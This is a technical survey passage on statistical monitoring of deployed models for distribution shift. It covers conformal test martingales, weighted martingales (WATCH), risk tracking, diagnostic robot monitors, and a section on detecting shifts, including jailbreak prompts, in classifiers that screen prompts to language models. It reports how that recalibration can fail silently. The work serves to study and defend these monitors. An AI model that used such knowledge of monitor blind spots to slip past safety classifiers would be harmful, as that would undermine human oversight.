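An alarm from a conformal martingale is evidence that the data have changed, but the system may still be working well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change, but the predictions may improve, because young adults are common in the training data and their risk is low and easy to predict. The predictions for children could become wrong if a new microbe causes severe sepsis in them, even though the mix of patients may stay the same. A monitor that scores only the inputs would miss this change.

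An improvement can set off an alarm. Suppose the model makes large errors on 10% of young patients and 50% of older ones, and the reference set is split equally between the two groups, so 30% of its errors are large. If young patients become 80% of admissions, only 18% of new errors are large. A gambler who bets on this difference gains about 0.038 in log wealth per patient, and the wealth passes 100 after about 120 patients.

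Scores based on prediction errors tie alarms more closely to harm. On the wine data, Vovk and colleagues found that the martingales grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most. But in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show that such a score may still not separate harmful changes from harmless ones. They simulated a classifier trained on data in which 25% of cases belonged to one class. That share rose gradually from 10% to 45% in one stream, which did little harm, and from 50% to 85% in another, which greatly increased the error rate. The martingales behaved much the same on both streams. The martingales had no clean reference data, which partly explains their weak performance on the harmful stream.

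### Testing for harm when outcomes arrive

If the correct answers become known after the predictions, a monitor can test directly whether the system has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas track its risk, meaning its average loss. The loss must have known limits. A simple choice is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the loss on labelled nominal data that the model has not seen, and compute an upper confidence bound U on the nominal risk. Let δ_S be the largest permitted probability that U is too low.
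2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in risk that users will accept.
3. As labels arrive in operation, update a lower confidence bound L_t on the current risk. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U + ε.

A false alarm requires either U to be too low or some L_t to be too high, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitor runs.

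Betting can supply the confidence sequence. For each candidate risk m, a gambler bets that the losses average more than m. Each loss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(loss − m), where the stake λ is at least zero. If the true risk is m or less, the gambler's expected wealth does not grow, so the wealth reaches 1/δ_T with probability at most δ_T. The monitor rules out every m whose wealth has reached 1/δ_T, and L_t is the largest m ruled out so far.

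Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on 1,000 held-out cases, U is 12.5%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The monitor must rule out a risk of 17.5%. If the error rate rises to 30%, the best stake multiplies the wealth by 1.71 after each error and by 0.85 after each correct prediction. With δ_T at 2.5%, the wealth must reach 40, which takes about 79 labels. If the error rate rises only to 20%, reaching 40 takes about 1,770 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another detector for harmful changes. Its expected delay is also shorter for larger increases in loss.

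When the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas track its average since deployment, using a confidence sequence that allows the risk to vary. This average responds slowly to a late change. If the error rate jumps to 30% after 10,000 predictions at 10%, the average takes another 6,000 predictions to reach 17.5%. As with betting monitors, starting a new test at every observation remedies this. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length (ARL) is at least 1/δ.

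In a test on handwritten digits with several artificial corruptions, the method was set to tolerate a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the corruptions shown, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another test, on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently worsened performance by more than the tolerated amount.

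### When labels are late or missing

Waiting for labels adds to the detection delay. In the braking simulation, engineers could work out the true distance for each frame after the car had stopped, but a collision might have happened by then. Risk tracking can therefore help decide whether the car should make another trip, but not whether it should brake now.

If labelling is expensive, people can label a random sample. With one frame in 100 labelled, collecting the 79 labels in the example would take 7,900 frames, or about 6.6 minutes. The choice of frames must not depend on how they look, because labelling mainly the strange ones would probably exaggerate the risk. Prediction-powered inference can give a more precise estimate from a small sample by using predicted labels for most cases and a few true labels to correct the predictions' average error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of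 Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this method to test whether the running risk has risen too far above its nominal level.

If the relation between inputs and correct answers changes but the input distribution does not, a monitor without labels or outcomes cannot detect the change, because the data it receives are distributed as before. Engineers can only watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as disagreement with a second sensor, and treat an input alarm as a reason to collect labels.

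### Weighting the reference data

The weighted conformal test martingales of Prinster and colleagues allow the inputs to change while testing whether their relation to the correct answers stays the same. They do this by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an input x is the density ratio w(x) = g(x)/f(x), where f is its density in the reference data and g its density now. The p-value becomes

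p = Σ w̃_i · (1[α_i > α_new] + θ · 1[α_i = α_new]),

where the α_i are the scores, θ is a uniform random number, and the w̃_i are the weights scaled to sum to 1. The sum includes the new case. Equal weights give the ordinary conformal p-value.

In the hospital example, the share of young patients rises from 50% to 80%, so each young reference patient gets a weight of 1.6 and each older one 0.4. The weighted share of large errors in the reference data then falls from 30% to 18%, the same as among new patients. The p-values are uniform again, so the gambler has no advantage.

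WATCH runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main martingale scores each case by its prediction error and starts with equal weights. The second scores only the inputs, by their distance to the nearest reference input.
2. When the second martingale reaches a set level, WATCH freezes the reference set and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier's odds provide an estimate of the density ratio.
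3. The main martingale continues with weighted p-values and raises the alarm if it reaches its threshold.

The combination of results suggests a cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The inputs changed, and the weights absorbed the change |
| High | High | The inputs changed too much for the weights to absorb |
| Low | High | The relation between inputs and correct answers changed |

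These readings are uncertain. Both martingales can also be high because the inputs and the relation changed together, and the input martingale may be low only because its score responds poorly to the change.

A change that the weights account for can still be harmful. If older patients instead became 80% of admissions, the rate of large errors would rise from 30% to 42%, but correct weights would also account for this change. The weighted prediction intervals would widen so that they still contained the true value at the target rate. This protects a doctor who uses the intervals, but a braking controller that uses only the point estimate doesn't benefit from wider intervals, so it also needs risk tracking.

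### What the weighted guarantee requires

The false-alarm guarantee requires a correct density ratio. In one simulation, logistic regression was too simple to distinguish the old inputs from the new ones, and its poor weights led to an alarm. When a neural network estimated the weights instead, the monitor adjusted to the same change without raising an alarm. An alarm can therefore mean that the density-ratio estimate is wrong, even if the model's errors have not grown.

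The second requirement, which Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency, is that once the earlier observations are known, their order gives no further information about the next one. Independent observations satisfy this, but video frames generally do not, because each frame resembles the one before it. The first versions of the paper omitted the condition. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which each p-value is uniform on its own, yet a gambler can make an average profit of 8.3% on a bet when the null hypothesis is true.

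The practical version also reuses one frozen reference set, so its p-values share that set's sampling error. Prinster and colleagues note that drawing fresh reference data for every p-value would solve this. Without fresh data, the guarantee assumes that the reference scores match their true distribution exactly, which only a very large set can approximate.

### How the weighted monitor performed

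Prinster and colleagues' main test of a harmless change used a survey of medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 cases, they began sampling more young and highly educated people. The standard martingale raised an alarm, even though the model's ordinary prediction intervals then contained the true value more often than the target of 90%. The weighted method narrowed the intervals, kept their coverage close to 90%, and raised no alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs.

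They then changed the relation between inputs and outputs in three datasets and compared the weighted martingale with risk tracking. The table gives the average delay, measured in observations.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, PFA 1% | Risk tracking, PFA 1% | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts, ARL 20,000 | Restarted risk tracking, ARL 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
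| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale's large advantage under a limit on the probability of false alarm (PFA) mostly disappears when both methods restart. Risk tracking also used less information, because it recorded only whether each interval missed the true value, while the martingale used the size of the error. Unweighted martingales detected changes about as fast as weighted ones. Restarted risk tracking took 82 to 216 seconds of computing time per run, compared with less than one second for the martingale.

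The weighted martingale reduced the average number of unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on corrupted digit images and from 34.3 to 12.2 on mildly corrupted photographs. But the researchers had mixed some corrupted images into the validation data to improve the weights, so the monitor had examples of the change in advance.

### Finding the cause with several martingales

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024; presented at Robotics: Science and Systems 2025) attaches separate monitors to different parts of a system. Each is a copy of Luo and colleagues' recency-prediction monitor, in which a network tries to tell new samples from old ones. In the aircraft taxiing simulation, one monitor receives the camera images and another the plane's position and heading errors relative to the centreline. A degraded camera changes the images first, while an unfamiliar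 airport also changes how the plane moves. The monitor that raises the first alarm indicates the cause.

Over 100 trials, the method detected a noisy camera after 14.9 samples on average and a new airport after 21.7. Conformal martingales with nearest-neighbour scores needed 38.1 and 62.8 samples. Neither method raised a false alarm. On the floating robot, the method took 23.5 steps to detect noise added to the images and 18.2 to detect a new starting position, while the conformal martingale took 31.9 and 58.3.

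Another test added a third monitor for brightness. The correct monitor raised the first alarm in every trial with a noisy camera or a new environment, and in 89% of trials with a brightness change. The order matters because the wrong monitors often raise alarms too. With a noisy camera, the environment monitor raised an alarm after 26.2 samples on average, about 11 samples after the correct one.

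The repair worked clearly better when the diagnosis was right. The table gives the mean squared error of the position and heading estimates, which was 0.17 before the change.

| Response | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Repair meant for the other cause | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Correct repair | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The correct repair was a new sensor for the noisy camera, and retraining with extra weight on recent data for the new airport.

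Hindy and colleagues also compared this approach with scheduled maintenance that carried out every repair at fixed intervals. Over simulated lifetimes of 1,000 steps, scheduled maintenance averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes, depending on the settings, while the monitors prevented all of them. Maintenance performed twice as often as changes occurred had a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 compared with 0.281), but still allowed 3.8 crashes because a change soon after one service could cause a crash before the next.

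In these tests the researchers knew the possible causes and had built a monitor for each. An unexpected fault, such as a loose camera mount, would also set off one of the monitors first and could lead to the wrong repair.

### Choosing a response

The first response should limit damage while engineers look for the cause. A car can slow down, increase its following distance, or switch to a controller that does not rely on the suspect sensor. Hindy and colleagues point out that a sudden danger needs a fallback within the same episode, whereas retraining can wait.

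One wealth process can trigger responses of different severity. A car might slow down when the wealth reaches 20 and go for inspection when it reaches 1,000. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever slowing down needlessly is at most 5%, and the chance of a needless inspection is at most 0.1%. Both bounds hold without a correction for using two thresholds.

Engineers then need data from after the change, preferably with labels. The alarm comes later than the change, but the time when the wealth was lowest gives a rough estimate of when the change began. In the earlier ten-observation example, the wealth was lowest after observation 5, just before the small p-values started. Data collected after the low point can show whether the risk has risen and what has changed.

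If the change is harmful and likely to last, the model may need retraining. Vovk and colleagues suggest retraining when one of their three martingales crosses a threshold, as an alternative to waiting for two. The retrained model produces different scores, so the monitor needs a new reference set of data not used in the retraining.

Some systems can adapt while running. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes robots whose controllers use a conformal measure of uncertainty. The measure rises as conditions move away from the training data, so the robot can change its behaviour before anyone retrains it.

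The last step is to reset the monitor. If the change was harmless, engineers can add the new conditions to the nominal data to prevent repeated alarms about the same change. Adding them without first checking the risk could make a dangerous condition count as normal.

### Recalibrating safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested detection and recalibration on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with benign reference scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold using simulated streams without a change.

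Leong ran 800 tests covering five kinds of change, such as paraphrased prompts and publicly known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them, but only 694 counted as valid detections. In the other 106, it had raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

A classifier could set off these alarms without becoming less accurate. The reference prompts were benign and the new prompts were mostly harmful, so correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores would set off the alarm. More varied benign prompts also caused alarms. The false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when benign prompts came from several sources, including computer code and creative writing. The threshold therefore has to be set using the full range of traffic that the classifier will receive.

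After an alarm, the system weighted its calibration data by an estimated density ratio, much as WATCH does. For three of the four classifiers, this recalibration failed without warning. There were only a few hundred examples, each a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, so the model that estimated the ratio could separate the old examples from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration example a ratio near zero, and a lower limit on the weights then made them all equal. Equal weights meant that no adaptation had taken place, but the effective sample size, a common check on weights, looked ideal at 300 out of 300.

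Leong found that reducing each example to 32 numbers before estimating the weights partly fixed the problem. With a target of 90%, the share of jailbreak prompts whose prediction set contained the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the failure returned for both. Leong measured this improvement only on the jailbreak prompts. The calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the test did not isolate a change in the inputs. Engineers who use density ratios can at least check what share of the weights is at the lower limit.

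### False alarms after resets and across monitors

If nothing ever changes, resetting a monitor after each alarm barely weakens a PFA guarantee. With a PFA of 5% and p-values that are independent and uniform, each reset leaves at most a 5% chance of another false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.05 + 0.05² + …, or about 0.053. But each reset after a real change or routine service starts a new nominal period with its own 5% risk. After 19 such resets, the bound on the chance of at least one false alarm is 20 × 5%, or 100%.

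Engineers can keep the total at α by giving each successive period a smaller share of the risk, such as 6α/(π²k²) for the kth period. With α at 5%, the threshold is about 33 in the first period and 3,300 in the tenth. An ARL guarantee doesn't require this division, because the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules keep their long-run false-alarm rate through restarts.

Leong also tested a monitor that starts a new martingale at every observation and keeps the latest 50. Each martingale sets off an alarm when it reaches 50/α, which is 1,000 for an α of 5%. Even with valid martingales, this threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only over the first 50 observations, because each later observation adds another martingale. At most 1% of the nominal test streams set off an alarm, but those streams reused the 500 reference scores. To keep the 5% limit indefinitely, the monitor would need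 to give successive martingales decreasing shares of that risk, as the restarted monitors of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas do.

The false-alarm risks of monitors that run side by side add up, as they do for combined robot monitors. With a threshold of 100 each, three monitors of Hindy and colleagues have a total bound of 3%, and raising each threshold to 300 brings it back to 1%. An alarm then takes at least 16 correct guesses instead of 13, which is a small increase. This correction is valid however strongly the monitors depend on one another. Averaging their wealth and keeping the threshold at 100 does not guarantee the 1% bound in general, because each wealth process may be fair only to a gambler who sees only that monitor's p-values or guesses. Hindy and colleagues leave better ways of combining correlated monitors to future work.

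If K monitors with an average run length (ARL) guarantee each use a threshold of c and restart separately, together they can produce up to K/c false alarms per observation in the long run. Multiplying every threshold by K brings this limit back to 1/c. This correction does not limit the chance of a wrong diagnosis, because after a real change, a monitor that points to the wrong cause may still be responding to a genuine change in its data.
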